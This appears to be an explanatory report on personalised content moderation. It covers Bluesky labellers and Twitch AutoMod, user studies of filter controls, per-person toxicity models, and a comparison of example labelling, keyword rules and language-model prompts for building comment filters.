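AutoMod flagged 41% of the hateful messages in DynaHate and 41% of the harmless ones, so for these messages a flag gave the streamer no information about whether a message was hateful. This is a worst case, because people wrote many of the messages to mislead classifiers.

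The remedy is a better way of scoring messages. The researchers also gave Twitch's guidelines to several language models and report that, on a sample of 10,000 messages, AutoMod had lower recall than the models. A streamer who switched to a language model would still face false alarms over ordinary argument.

### Labels that each reader interprets

On Bluesky, a social network that resembles the old Twitter, a labelling service, or labeller, attaches labels such as "rude" to posts. Each reader chooses whether the app hides posts with a given label, covers them with a warning, or shows them with just a small badge.

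Bluesky runs a labelling service for all its users, and since March 2024 anyone can run another. Bluesky (2024) gave the example of an imaginary "Spider Shield", which people who fear spiders could subscribe to in order to hide photos of spiders. Whoever runs a labelling service defines its labels and suggests a default response, which subscribers can change. The labels can come from volunteers who read reports, a classifier, or both.

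*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) lists Bluesky's default settings as "hide" for rude posts and threats but "warn" for "intolerant" posts, which discriminate against protected groups. Some readers would prefer the reverse, and they can switch the settings in a few taps.

However, the reader cannot change how readily the service applies a label. Bluesky's published code turns a classifier's scores for images into labels at fixed cutoffs, such as 0.96 for self-harm. Insults have no such score, since human moderators applied all of the "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" labels in 2025, according to Bluesky's *2025 Transparency Report* (2026). A community labeller that used a classifier could give its subscribers a coarse threshold by publishing "slightly rude" and "very rude" as separate labels.

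Human judgement should suit such labels, but it is slow and reaches few posts. Singh and colleagues analysed Bluesky's public record of labels for 2025 and found that half of the "rude" labels were applied more than 8.4 days after the post. Most people who were going to read the post had probably done so by then. Bluesky applied about 295,000 "rude" labels that year, or one for every 4,800 of the 1.41 billion posts users wrote.

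To check quality, the researchers judged 1,000 labelled posts and agreed that 83.7% were harmful, but they agreed on only 57 of the 112 labelled "rude". Nearly all of those posts were replies, which the researchers read without the surrounding conversation, so the moderators may have had good reasons that the researchers could not see. Still, "hide" is the default for this label, so readers who keep that setting may miss quite a few posts they would not have minded.

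In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled 6, a recall of 22%. With so few harmful posts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 41%. All six labels were automatic, mostly for sexual or graphic images. Bluesky had labelled none of the 17 posts that would have needed a human's label. The setting to hide rude posts hides only those a moderator has labelled, so it is much weaker than its wording suggests for a reader who wants to avoid insults.

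Bluesky has since added a faster filter that works more like a conventional classifier. In October 2025 it began detecting toxic, spammy or off-topic replies and hiding them behind an extra click, unless the reader follows the person who wrote them. Bluesky reports that daily complaints about antisocial behaviour fell by about 79%. Some of that drop may have happened only because fewer people saw the replies.

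Users cannot remove Bluesky's own moderation service from the Bluesky app, so avoiding it requires a different app on the same network. They can change how the app treats posts that the service labels as rude or sexual, but cannot restore a post that the company has taken down. Bluesky also runs labellers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with local law. These labellers have no user settings and apply to people who connect from those countries. Singh and colleagues counted only 115 labels from them, and none from the Indian or Russian labeller.

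An author who thinks a label is wrong can appeal, which may change the result for every reader. On 30 October 2026, *Introducing the moderation inbox* (Rodericks, 2026) announced a test version of an inbox for such appeals in the Bluesky app. Until then, authors usually got no message when Bluesky labelled a post as adult content.

### How many people use these controls

Bluesky's open design lets researchers count its labellers. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) reports that 62 accounts had announced themselves as labellers by May 2024. *Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) found 307 active labellers in April 2025. By then, community labellers had issued 34.5 million labels, almost three times as many as Bluesky's official services.

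Those totals measure how active the labellers are, not how many people use their labels. Many labels have nothing to do with abuse. For example, the fifth most active community labeller in 2024 served Japanese players of the game *Final Fantasy 14*.

The number of people who subscribe to labellers is not public because, according to Bluesky, only the servers that handle a reader's requests can tell which labellers that reader has chosen. The closest public figure is for blocklists, which are shared lists of accounts to block. Sokoto and colleagues found that 2.52% of Bluesky's 34 million users, or roughly 860,000 people, subscribed to at least one blocklist, while 12.6% had blocked somebody individually. Both percentages include abandoned accounts, so the shares among active users must be higher.

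Blocklist use suggests that only a small minority of users subscribe to other people's moderation. But blocklists hide people rather than texts and are older than community labellers, so the number of labeller subscribers could be well above or below 860,000. Only about 3% of Bluesky's users reported a post in 2025, even though reporting takes just a few taps. There seem to be no comparable public figures for AutoMod's levels or YouTube's comment settings.

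Subscribers also depend on labellers continuing to operate. According to *Last Month in Bluesky* (2024), the two largest labellers for content moderation closed in June 2024. One of them, Aegis, mainly served LGBTQ and marginalised users and shut down after members of that community criticised its moderators' behaviour and some of its labels. Funding was also limited, as AT Protocol's *Labeling Services Microgrants* set aside $10,000 in total for new labellers and had stopped taking applications by 2025.

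The system remains in place. Bluesky planned to revisit labels and outside moderation services in 2026, and that November AT Protocol's *Moderation in Spaces* still described moderation on the network as layered.

### What users made of sliders and switches

Low uptake could mean that people are happy with the defaults, or that they find the controls too confusing or too much work. For *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, Shagun Jhaver and colleagues interviewed 24 social media users while they tried four controls on a simulated feed: a word filter, an on-off switch for toxicity, and sliders for intensity and proportion. The feed contained tweets from the 17,280-person survey, so participants could see at once which posts disappeared.

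The two sliders look alike, and a label such as "some toxicity" could describe either, but they control different things. An intensity slider sets how toxic a post may be, while a proportion slider sets how much of the toxic material gets through. In a feed with five mildly toxic posts and five vicious ones, an intensity slider set halfway might show the five mild posts. A proportion slider set halfway might also show five posts, but some of them would be vicious.

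Participants ran into this kind of uncertainty. From the interviews, Jhaver and colleagues concluded that such tools need clearer definitions of their levels and categories, and more example posts showing what each setting does. They also recommend letting users make exceptions for particular groups or cultural settings, since a friend may jokingly use words that would be insulting from a stranger.

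Many participants were reluctant to choose strict settings even when they understood them. They worried about missing relevant posts, and some wanted to hear people out even if the content might offend them. Others preferred to ignore offensive posts, and a few had become frustrated enough to leave a platform. In the threshold formula, people who worry about missing posts would give false positives a large weight. A high threshold or no filter may be the right choice for them, so low uptake doesn't prove that the tools have failed.

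The participants still held platforms responsible, even with personal controls. They recognised that using the settings takes mental work, and they thought platforms and lawmakers should share that burden. The same argument had taken place publicly in 2021, when Intel presented Bleep, a filter for voice chat in games with a slider for each kind of abuse, including misogyny. One trans gamer welcomed it as an alternative to muting people one at a time. Another commenter asked why users should have to do the filtering.

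Twenty-four interviews are too few to show how common each view is. Jhaver and Zhang's survey of US adults is better evidence. It found that 52.4% preferred relying on a personal setting for hate speech over the platform's default moderation, but given the sample size, that margin is too small to conclude that most US adults agree.

To reduce the work, Jhaver and colleagues suggest that platforms should let users adjust their settings gradually and should also infer preferences from things users already do, such as reporting posts. Users would then not have to guess in advance what "some toxicity" will look like.

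## Models that learn one person's judgements from labelled examples

A reader labels some comments "hide" or "show", and the software fits the scores to those labels, changing only what that reader sees. The resulting personal model can rank comments in a different order, which a threshold cannot do. In experiments so far, though, much of the gain on abusive text seems to come from learning how strict each person is, which a threshold could also capture.

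### How a personal model reorders comments

In most modern classifiers, an encoder turns the text into a list of numbers. An output layer then multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1.

Real encoders produce hundreds of numbers, few of which have an obvious meaning. Suppose there are only two, one for swearing and one for hostility towards a person. Take two comments from the 17,280-person survey, the sweary compliment that Perspective scored at 0.83 and the insulting tweet that it scored at 0.48. This output layer would reproduce both scores:

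score = σ(3.6 × swearing + 1.9 × hostility − 2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The compliment has a 1 for swearing and a 0 for hostility, so its score is σ(1.6) = 0.83. The tweet has the reverse, so its score is σ(−0.1) = 0.48.

Suppose a reader labels several friendly, sweary comments "show" and several insults "hide". Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error between each score and its label, so the weight for swearing falls and the weight for hostility rises. If the weights reach 0.5 for swearing and 4 for hostility, the compliment scores 0.18 and the tweet 0.88. Any threshold between those scores then shows the compliment and hides the tweet, as this reader wants.

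If training had changed only the constant, from −2 to −3, both scores would have fallen but their order would have stayed the same. A model that learns only a constant for each person is therefore equivalent to a personal threshold. The reader's labels can reorder comments only if they change how much particular features of the text count.

### Output layers and vectors for each person

The most direct design gives each person their own output layer on top of one shared encoder. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) built such a model on Google's BERT encoder in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*. They used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal by three crowd workers. Each label updated the shared encoder and the output layer of the worker who gave it. Only the 106 workers with at least 50 training posts got a layer.

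On posts that raters disagreed about, Muhumuza and colleagues' model was 54.5% accurate, compared with 57.9% for an ordinary model trained on majority labels. They averaged the predictions of all 106 layers, which they acknowledge can hide minority views that individual layers have learned. A personal filter would use only its owner's layer, so the fair test would be how well that layer predicts its owner's other labels.

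A more compact design stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each person. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, add this vector to the encoder's input, so it can affect how the encoder processes the whole text. They first multiply it by a weight that depends on both the text and the person:

weight = (W_s × s) · (W_a × a)

Here, s summarises the text, a is the person's vector, and W_s and W_a are tables of numbers that everyone shares. Someone's vector can therefore matter a lot for a joke about religion and hardly at all for one about football. Training adjusts the vectors together with the rest of the model, and the vectors add less than 1% to its size.

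Deng and colleagues tried a second vector, the average of the learned vectors for the labels a person has given. With two possible labels, this average depends only on the share of texts the person called offensive, so it measures how strict they are.

They tested both vectors on a dataset in which 819 people had labelled an average of 60 texts each as offensive or not. Without information about the person, six encoders predicted individual labels with 75% to 76% accuracy. The strictness vector raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. The personal vector lowered it for four of the six encoders.

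On a dataset about emotions, in which 82 people gave an average of 2,361 labels each, the personal vector raised accuracy by 2.5 to 7 points. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but 60 labels may be too few to learn hundreds of numbers about someone.

### Four labels or eighteen

In *Controversy and Conformity*, Kanclerz, Figas and colleagues (2021) reported one of the earliest results for abusive text. They used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that crowd workers had rated from very aggressive to very friendly. They kept 2,450 people who had each rated many comments, and divided them into ten groups. They trained a classifier on nine groups and tested it on the tenth, so every person in a test was new to it. Its only information about each of these people came from between 1 and 20 comments that the person had already labelled.

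The simplest version described each person by how often they agreed with the majority. Suppose a new user labels four comments, and agrees with the majority on one of the two it called aggressive and both of the two it called harmless. The user's agreement rates are 50% for aggressive comments, 100% for harmless ones and 75% overall, which suggests someone more tolerant than average. A second set of rates weighted agreement with a large majority more heavily than agreement with a narrow one.

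The other versions used the content of the labelled comments. One averaged the comments the person had called aggressive and, separately, those they had called harmless. Another kept every labelled comment as a separate input.

| What the classifier received about the person | Comments labelled | Gain in F1 over the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Rates of agreement with the majority | 4 | 5.7 points |
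| Average aggressive and average harmless comment | 4 | 7.3 points |
| Every labelled comment separately | 18 | more than 10 points |

One label was enough for an improvement. Models based on agreement rates gained very little from labels beyond the fifteenth, and the best of them was only 2.7 points behind the best model overall. Kanclerz and colleagues recommend asking for four or five labels, as a compromise between improving accuracy and not annoying the user.

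The choice of comments to label also mattered, and controversial ones usually worked better than aggressive or random ones. Kanclerz and colleagues measured controversy by entropy, which is 1 bit when raters split evenly and 0.29 bits when they split 95 to 5. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, a model can learn little from a new user's answer about how that user differs from others.

These models probably could not rank comments differently for different people. Kanclerz and colleagues used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, as in the formula with two features. The information about a person was entered as separate inputs, so it added the same amount to the total for every comment that person saw. If the models were as plain as the paper describes, they learned a personal threshold from a few labels. The study is therefore close to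 a held-out test of personal thresholds on a shared score, and the result favours personal thresholds.

The size of the gain is less certain because the shared model was a weak baseline. For the most controversial tenth of comments, its F1 was 21.3%, compared with 44.0% for the best personal version. But on comments where half of the ratings are "aggressive", a filter that hid everything would have an F1 of 67%. The shared model must have missed most of what people objected to, and a lower threshold for everyone might have closed part of the gap. The team also excluded anyone who had rated none of their profile comments aggressive, so the results do not cover the most tolerant readers.

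### A person's examples in a language model's prompt

A large language model can adapt to a user through in-context learning, without being trained on that person's labels. The system keeps a list of comments the user has labelled, puts some of them in the prompt with their labels, and asks the model to label a new comment. A new user can start with one example, and deleting a label from the list removes its influence completely.

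The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition tested how well models could predict a person's new labels from their earlier ones. The overall winning system, described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025), used the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Sorensen and Choi first trained it on other datasets in which people disagree, and then on the competition's data in the same format as the final prompts. This trained the model to infer a person's judgements from a list of examples.

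| Task | Own labels in the prompt | Error with all of them | Error with only one | Error when always giving the most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony (share wrong) | about 16 | 28.9% | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Sarcasm (distance from the person's rating) | about 29 | 0.156 | 0.185 | 0.239 |

None of the competition's tasks was about toxicity. For irony, which is also a yes-or-no judgement about short online exchanges, about 15 extra labels prevented only 1.6 errors per 100 texts. Without the extra training, the same model with the same examples got 33.6% wrong, more than if it had always given the most frequent label. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, got 31.2% wrong without the extra training, so today's much larger models may need less of it.

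*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the runner-up in predicting individuals' labels, which also put people's past labels in prompts. The work focused on choosing the examples and kept the rest of the prompt simple. The system's error rate for irony was 30.0%.

Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, applied in-context learning to toxic comments, spam text messages and negative film reviews. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with up to 128 examples in the prompt for each task. For toxicity, the best F1 was 0.971, almost the same as the 0.969 of a BERT model trained on 4,000 comments. Both scores measure agreement with general labels, not with one person's judgements.

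Zhang and colleagues simulated a personal preference by changing the label of a whole category. They imagined a user who did not mind toxic comments and added up to eight such comments, labelled harmless, to the prompt. One or two were enough for the model to follow this preference when the prompt contained few other examples. As the number of general examples grew towards 128, one or two were no longer enough, but four or more kept the success rate high. With eight of the user's examples and a written definition that called toxic text harmless, the model let through about 99% of the toxic comments.

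The opposite test, blocking toxicity as a new category, was too easy to reveal much about personalisation. The model blocked more than 98% of toxic comments once it had enough examples of spam and negative reviews, even before the user had supplied any toxic examples. Readers rarely accept or reject all toxic comments, so neither test shows whether a model can learn from a few examples to separate friendly swearing from insults.

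Performance also fell on ordinary posts. With 48 general examples, F1 for harmful content was 0.887 on the standard datasets and 0.795 on 3,000 posts from the social network Mastodon. Replacing the examples with labelled Mastodon posts did not help, but having a language model add a short reason to each label raised F1 to 0.875 and cut the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged from 22.4% to 1.9%. A filter's users could write the reasons themselves, though that would make labelling slower.

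The four designs ask different things of the service and of a new user:

| Design | Stored for each person | Trained | What a new user must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own output layer | The layer's weights | The encoder and everyone's layers | Dozens of labels, then training |
| Own vector | One list of numbers | The encoder and everyone's vectors | Dozens of labels or more, then training |
| Agreement with the majority | A few rates | One classifier for everyone | About 4 to 15 labels on comments that others have rated |
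| Examples in a prompt | The labelled comments | Nothing for that person | One label or more |

Personalising a model through its prompt requires no training for each user, but it takes more computation to run. Sorensen and Choi's model processed an average of about 2,500 tokens, or word pieces, to judge one text. Using an output layer or a vector for each user adds almost no computation when scoring a comment.

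### Whether demographic data helps

Instead of asking new users to label examples, a service could ask for their age or gender. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues tested this approach in *Beyond Demographics* (2025), using five datasets of individual ratings, including one on offensive Reddit comments. They trained Llama 3, an open model from Meta, with various information about each rater. For people whose other ratings were in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved predictions. Adding an arbitrary identification number improved them much more, and adding the demographic details to the number brought no substantial further gain.

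The demographic details seem to have worked largely as a substitute for the number. They helped most for people whose combination of details nobody else in the data shared, and did not consistently help for people with common combinations. Neither the details nor the number made a noticeable difference for people the model had never seen.

Similarly, when Sorensen and Choi removed demographic details from prompts that contained examples, the error rate for irony rose only from 28.9% to 29.5%, and the error rate for sarcasm did not change. However, *When the Majority is Wrong* found that demographic details improved predictions, while identification numbers made them worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues also tested only four attributes, and only on raters in the United States. Still, asking a new user for a few labels seems better than asking for a date of birth, and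 the labels reveal less about the user's identity.

### Shrinkage for users with few labels

A user's first labels are informative but unreliable. Suppose users want, on average, to hide 20% of comments that swear without insulting anyone. A new user labels five such comments and hides three. Their own rate is 60%, but about 6% of average users would hide three or more out of five by chance. If the service relied on the 60% alone, it would give many ordinary users an unusually strict filter.

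Shrinkage is the standard statistical remedy. It mixes the user's own estimate with the population's, and gives the user's more weight as labels accumulate:

estimate = n / (n + k) × own rate + k / (n + k) × population rate

Here n is the number of labels, and k is the number at which both rates count equally. With k = 20, the results for two users with the same rate of 60% are:

| Labels (n) | Hidden by the user | Weight of own rate | Mixed estimate |
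|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5 / 25 = 0.20 | 0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 20% = 28% |
| 100 | 60 | 100 / 120 = 0.83 | 0.83 × 60% + 0.17 × 20% = 53% |

If both users consider the two kinds of error equally bad, their threshold is 0.5. The filter shows such comments to the user with 5 labels and hides them from the user with 100. For a user with no labels, the filter uses the population rate, which is the same as using the shared model.

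The right k is the variance of a single label around a person's true rate, divided by the variance of true rates between people, so it is smaller when people differ more. In this example, k = 20 fits if people's true rates have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 20 points, k would be 3, and the user with five labels would get an estimate of 45% instead of 28%. A service can estimate k from users who have already labelled many comments.

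The same idea works for whole models. Training starts from the shared output layer and penalises weights more the further they move from it, so a personal weight moves far only if many labels support the change. The labels also have to cover the relevant kinds of comment. Someone who has labelled 100 comments, only five of them with friendly swearing, is still almost a new user for that kind of comment.

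Shrinkage reduces the average error but increases it for unusual users. If the user with five labels really wants to hide 60% of such comments, the filter will treat that user as almost average until they have labelled many more. Unusual users gain most from a personal model, so a service that asks for only four or five labels will serve them worst.

### The limit set by people's own inconsistency

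More labels cannot make predictions perfect, because people do not always agree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), 16 crowd workers labelled the same texts twice, two weeks apart. The 50 texts they labelled for offensive language were chosen because earlier raters had disagreed about them. Participants gave the same answer both times in 74.4% of cases, while two different participants agreed in 68.3%. An earlier study of hate speech labels, by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, found similar consistency over a comparable interval.

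A personal model can do somewhat better than 74.4%, because it can predict a person's usual answer instead of copying one earlier answer. How much better depends on how the person's inconsistency is spread across texts. If people give their usual answer with the same probability q on every text, two answers match with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this to 0.744 gives q = 0.85, so a perfect model would be right 85% of the time. At the other extreme, people always give the same answer on about 49% of the texts and answer at random on the other 51%. A perfect model would then be right 49% + 51% / 2 = 74% of the time.

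Applying the same calculation to the agreement between people gives a limit of 68% to 80% for a shared model, which makes the same prediction for everyone. If the inconsistency has a similar pattern in both cases, perfect knowledge of each person's taste would add only about 5 or 6 percentage points on these texts. That figure is rough because it comes from only 16 people and 50 texts, and it is an average, so a few people might gain much more. Still, it suggests that the improvements Deng and colleagues measured may be small partly because there is little to gain.

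Raters can disagree without being careless. The raters in HateXplain marked the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts that some raters had called hateful and others merely offensive. In 58% of the pairs of raters who chose different labels, at least half of the words marked by either rater were marked by both. Some pairs marked exactly the same words. These raters apparently noticed the same things but set different thresholds for calling a post hateful, which again suggests that they differed in strictness.

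Inconsistency also complicates the advice to ask new users about controversial comments. These reveal the most about how people differ, but they may also be the comments people are least sure how to label. If each answer has an 85% chance of being the user's usual one, the chance that all four are is 0.85⁴, or 52%. A service could repeat one or two of the comments a few weeks later and give less weight to labels that change. This takes the user a few more clicks, but it would also show how accurate that user's filter can become.

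## Labels, rules and prompts compared as ways to build a personal filter

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compares filters that the same people built in three ways: labelling examples, writing keyword rules, and describing the unwanted comments to a language model in a prompt. The "user" here is a YouTube creator who filters the comments on their own videos. Prompts had the highest F1, largely because they removed more comments, but participants did not clearly prefer them.

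### One preference in three forms

Suppose a creator wants to remove personal attacks but keep heated argument. Four comments arrive under a video about gun policy:

| | Comment | The creator wants to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You are a moron." | Remove it |
| 2 | "This is a stupid law and you know it." | Keep it |
| 3 | "Did your mother help you write that?" | Remove it |
| 4 | "You are a moron, and so is everyone who voted for this law." | Remove it |

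With the labelling tool, the creator marks comments "Remove" or "Keep". A simple classifier called naive Bayes, which treats each number from an encoder as a separate piece of evidence, estimates the probability that the creator would remove a comment. After each batch of labels, the tool shows the creator the comments with probabilities closest to 0.5. For example, it would show a comment at 0.55 before one at 0.95, because the prediction for the second is already fairly certain. The creator doesn't have to explain how an attack differs from an argument, but the tool also provides no way to do so.

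The rule tool is a simpler version of Reddit's AutoMod, which is unrelated to Twitch's tool of the same name. Reddit's moderators can combine any number of conditions and use regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Wang and colleagues allowed at most two lists of phrases per rule, both of which had to match, and one list of exceptions. A language model suggested similar phrases, and the tool could also catch repeated letters, look-alike characters, plurals and other tenses. The creator might write:

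remove if the comment contains (moron, stupid, idiot) and (you, your), unless it contains (law, bill, policy)

This rule removes comment 1 and keeps comment 2, as intended. It misses comment 3, which contains no listed insult. It also misses comment 4, because the word "law" triggers the exception. Without the exception, the rule would catch comment 4 but also remove comment 2. The creator could add longer phrases, but these rarely match other comments. For example, one participant's rule included "You bonehead Democrats", which few other commenters are likely to write.

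With the prompt tool, the creator might write, "Remove comments that insult another person, but not angry comments about laws or arguments." They can add examples of both kinds and ask a language model to improve the wording. GPT-4 then classifies each comment using the description, and can recognise comment 3 as an insult without a list of words. But the description is unclear about whether to remove "The governor is a clown", so the model has to guess.

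### The experiment

Wang and colleagues recruited 37 people with no programming experience, mostly undergraduates, at two US universities. Participants imagined that their own videos on gun control had gone viral and drawn many comments. The team took 800 real comments from three videos by *The Young Turks*, a left-leaning online news show, choosing them so that about half scored above 0.7 on Perspective.

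Each participant first labelled 100 comments, which served as the test set for all their filters. They then used the three tools in random order, with a short tutorial and 15 minutes of working time for each, not counting time spent waiting for the software. The team saved each filter every 30 seconds and later interviewed 13 participants.

The table shows the average differences between the finished filters. An asterisk marks those that were statistically significant.

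| Comparison | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus labels | −0.003 | +0.074 | +0.205* | +0.141* |
| Prompts minus rules | +0.001 | −0.023 | +0.232* | +0.105* |
| Rules minus labels | −0.004 | +0.097* | −0.027 | +0.036 |

Prompts scored clearly higher than labels and rules on F1, but no higher on accuracy. On average, participants wanted to remove 35 of their 100 test comments, so prompts' higher recall means they caught about 7 more unwanted comments than labels did. Since accuracy was the same, prompts must also have removed about 7 more comments that participants wanted to keep. Compared with rules, prompts caught about 8 more unwanted comments and removed about 8 more that participants wanted to keep.

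Prompts therefore didn't help, on average, a creator who minds missed attacks and wrongly filtered comments equally, but they helped a lot if the creator minds a missed attack four times as much as a wrongly filtered comment.

Part of the prompts' lead in F1 may come from strictness alone. The labelling tool had no adjustable threshold, and a lower threshold might have raised its recall too. That would normally reduce precision, though, and prompts had no significant loss of precision. The language model therefore probably recognised more of what participants meant, but the experiment can't separate this from the effect of its greater strictness.

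Prompts were also faster. On average, participants reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes and 95% of their best recall within seven. After that, they changed their prompts less and less, while users of the other tools kept adding labels and keywords. The lead over rules shrank by about a third in the last ten minutes:

| Time spent | F1 lead of prompts over labels | F1 lead of prompts over rules |
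|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.159 | 0.155 |
| 10 minutes | 0.159 | 0.133 |
| 15 minutes | 0.141 | 0.105 |

Rules were still improving when time ran out, so someone who maintains a word list for months might get better results than the results here.

### Why precision stalled

The precision of rules and prompts barely improved after the first few minutes, mainly because participants tended to filter out new kinds of unwanted comments instead of narrowing the rules and prompts they already had, which they found harder.

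The tools removed a comment if any rule or prompt matched it, so adding one could only make the filter remove more. Suppose a filter removes 20 comments, 12 of them rightly, for a precision of 60%. The creator adds a prompt that removes 10 more, 6 of them rightly. Recall rises, but precision is still 18 out of 30, or 60%. To raise precision, the creator has to add a rule or prompt that is more precise than the existing filter, or narrow an existing one.

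Narrowing a rule was difficult even when the cause of a mistake was visible. The rule tool showed which phrase had triggered a removal, but the same phrase might be needed to catch real attacks. One participant tried to remove personal attacks on organisations by combining a list of attack phrases with a list of organisations, but a comment can match both lists without attacking an organisation.

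The prompt tool showed which prompt had removed a comment, but not how the model had interpreted it. One participant could not get it to tell mild insults, such as "fool", from serious attacks, and another could not get it to tell threats from other uses of "shoot" or "kill". A third could not work out why their filter had removed the comment "Jessica is the best". Some participants pasted a missed comment into the prompt as an example, but the model still let it through.

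Users who built a filter by labelling examples could not see which of their labels had caused a mistake. They could only add more labels and hope that the next version would be better.

Participants who got stuck with prompts often borrowed from the other two methods. Some listed forbidden words in the prompt, hoping that the model would catch spelling variants without generalising further. Others added examples, and four people used more than five. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) describes a later tool that divides each prompt into a general description, criteria for and against a match, and four examples, so that users can change one part at a time.

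### Which method people found easiest

Which method participants found easiest depended on how clearly they could state what they wanted. Those who could recognise an unwanted comment but couldn't define one found labelling easiest. Participants also rated labelling less mentally demanding and less frustrating than rules or prompts.

People who already had a clear, general preference, such as removing hate speech, found prompts easiest. For them, labelling was a slow way to express what they could have said in a sentence. One person wanted to remove calls for violence but could not find any to label. Another worried that the classifier might learn to remove every comment that mentioned Texas.

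Rules suited narrow topics. One participant said they would use rules after a distressing event such as a bombing, because a short list of words would cover it. A prompt about the same event might also remove comments on similar subjects.

When participants ranked the methods for real use, no method was significantly more popular than the others. With only 37 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the interviews suggest that people had different priorities. One participant would rather see some nasty comments than end up in an echo chamber, while another thought that seeing unwanted content was far worse than losing an extra post. Some people valued rules because they knew exactly what was in them. Knowing what a filter contains is especially important to volunteer moderators, who may have to justify a removal to the person who wrote the comment.

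Users also had to read less abuse when they built a filter with prompts. Participants reviewed an average of 53 comments with prompts, compared with 127 with rules and 133 with labels. This is a strong reason to choose prompts for people who want a filter because abuse upsets them.

### How far the result applies

Students judging English comments about American gun policy may not represent other creators. The selection of comments is a more serious problem for estimating how well these filters would work on a real channel.

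Suppose a filter catches 70% of unwanted comments and wrongly removes 20% of the rest. If 35 of 100 comments are unwanted, as in the experiment, it removes about 25 correctly and 13 wrongly, for a precision of 65%. On a channel where only 50 of 1,000 comments are unwanted, the same filter removes 35 correctly and 190 wrongly, and its precision falls to 16%. The extra removals that prompts made would therefore be a bigger drawback on an ordinary channel, since most of the comments removed would be harmless.

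The labelling method might also have done better with a different model. Its classifier learned each person's taste from scratch, whereas a personal model can start from a shared toxicity classifier. And the experiment did not test giving a language model a person's labels without a written description.

The prompt tool used a November 2023 version of GPT-4, with settings chosen for speed. It checked ten comments at a time and asked about each batch only once, because repeating each question and using the majority answer had often taken more than five minutes in a pilot study.

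### Newer models that apply a written policy

Some newer models are designed to apply whatever policy the user supplies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, which anyone can download. They take a policy and a text as input, reason about how the policy applies, and return a decision. A conventional classifier doesn't take a policy as input, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes.

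Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than prompted models, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). No individual will label that many comments, so this is a weak argument against using prompts for a personal filter.

No one seems to have repeated the three-way comparison with newer models. The closest test is *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), which compared written policies with examples but did not test keyword rules. Models were given either Bluesky's moderation policy of about 3,000 words or a set of examples containing posts that Bluesky had already labelled and some safe posts. The table shows the results on 1,000 random posts, of which human reviewers considered 2.7% harmful.

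| Model | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Written policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Written policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | Written policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 | Examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

For Gemini, the difference amounts to about one extra false alarm. The other two models were stricter with examples, catching more harmful posts but also flagging more harmless ones. In the experiment with students, written descriptions were the stricter method. Neither method is always stricter, so a user has to check how a particular model behaves.

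Examples also cost 2.7 times as much with Gemini and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6. Much of that cost was for processing images, so the difference should be smaller for text comments.

These results suggest that examples can match a written policy if the same capable model is used with both. They do not show which is better for a personal filter, because the policy belonged to a platform and was far more detailed than anything a participant wrote in 15 minutes.

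When Majumdar and colleagues added specific rules and exceptions to short definitions of each label, the models flagged roughly half as many random posts, and F1 improved by up to 25%. A user would not have to write all this detail alone. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that searches the web and drafts a full policy from a brief description. Two small models did better with these drafts than with a short definition or with examples.

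### Exceptions and strictness are still difficult

A preference such as "remove attacks but keep heated argument" depends on an exception, and strong models still have trouble with exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify which rules of a written policy were broken in a chatbot conversation. The best model, GPT-5.5, found exactly the right set of rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, and in 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others.

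The scoring is harsh because the policies averaged about 20 rules and one mistake counted as failure. If mistakes were independent, a model that was right about each rule 97% of the time would get all 20 right in 54% of cases, and one that was right 95% of the time would do so in 36%. Exceptions may therefore have raised the error rate per rule only from about 3% to 5%. A personal filter with two or three rules should lose much less accuracy than the headline figures suggest.

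Being too strict about what counts as a violation can be a bigger problem. *CoPE* (2025), which introduces a small model for applying written policies, reports that GPT-4o had 100% precision but only 17% recall on one set of harassment examples, so it missed about five in six violations.

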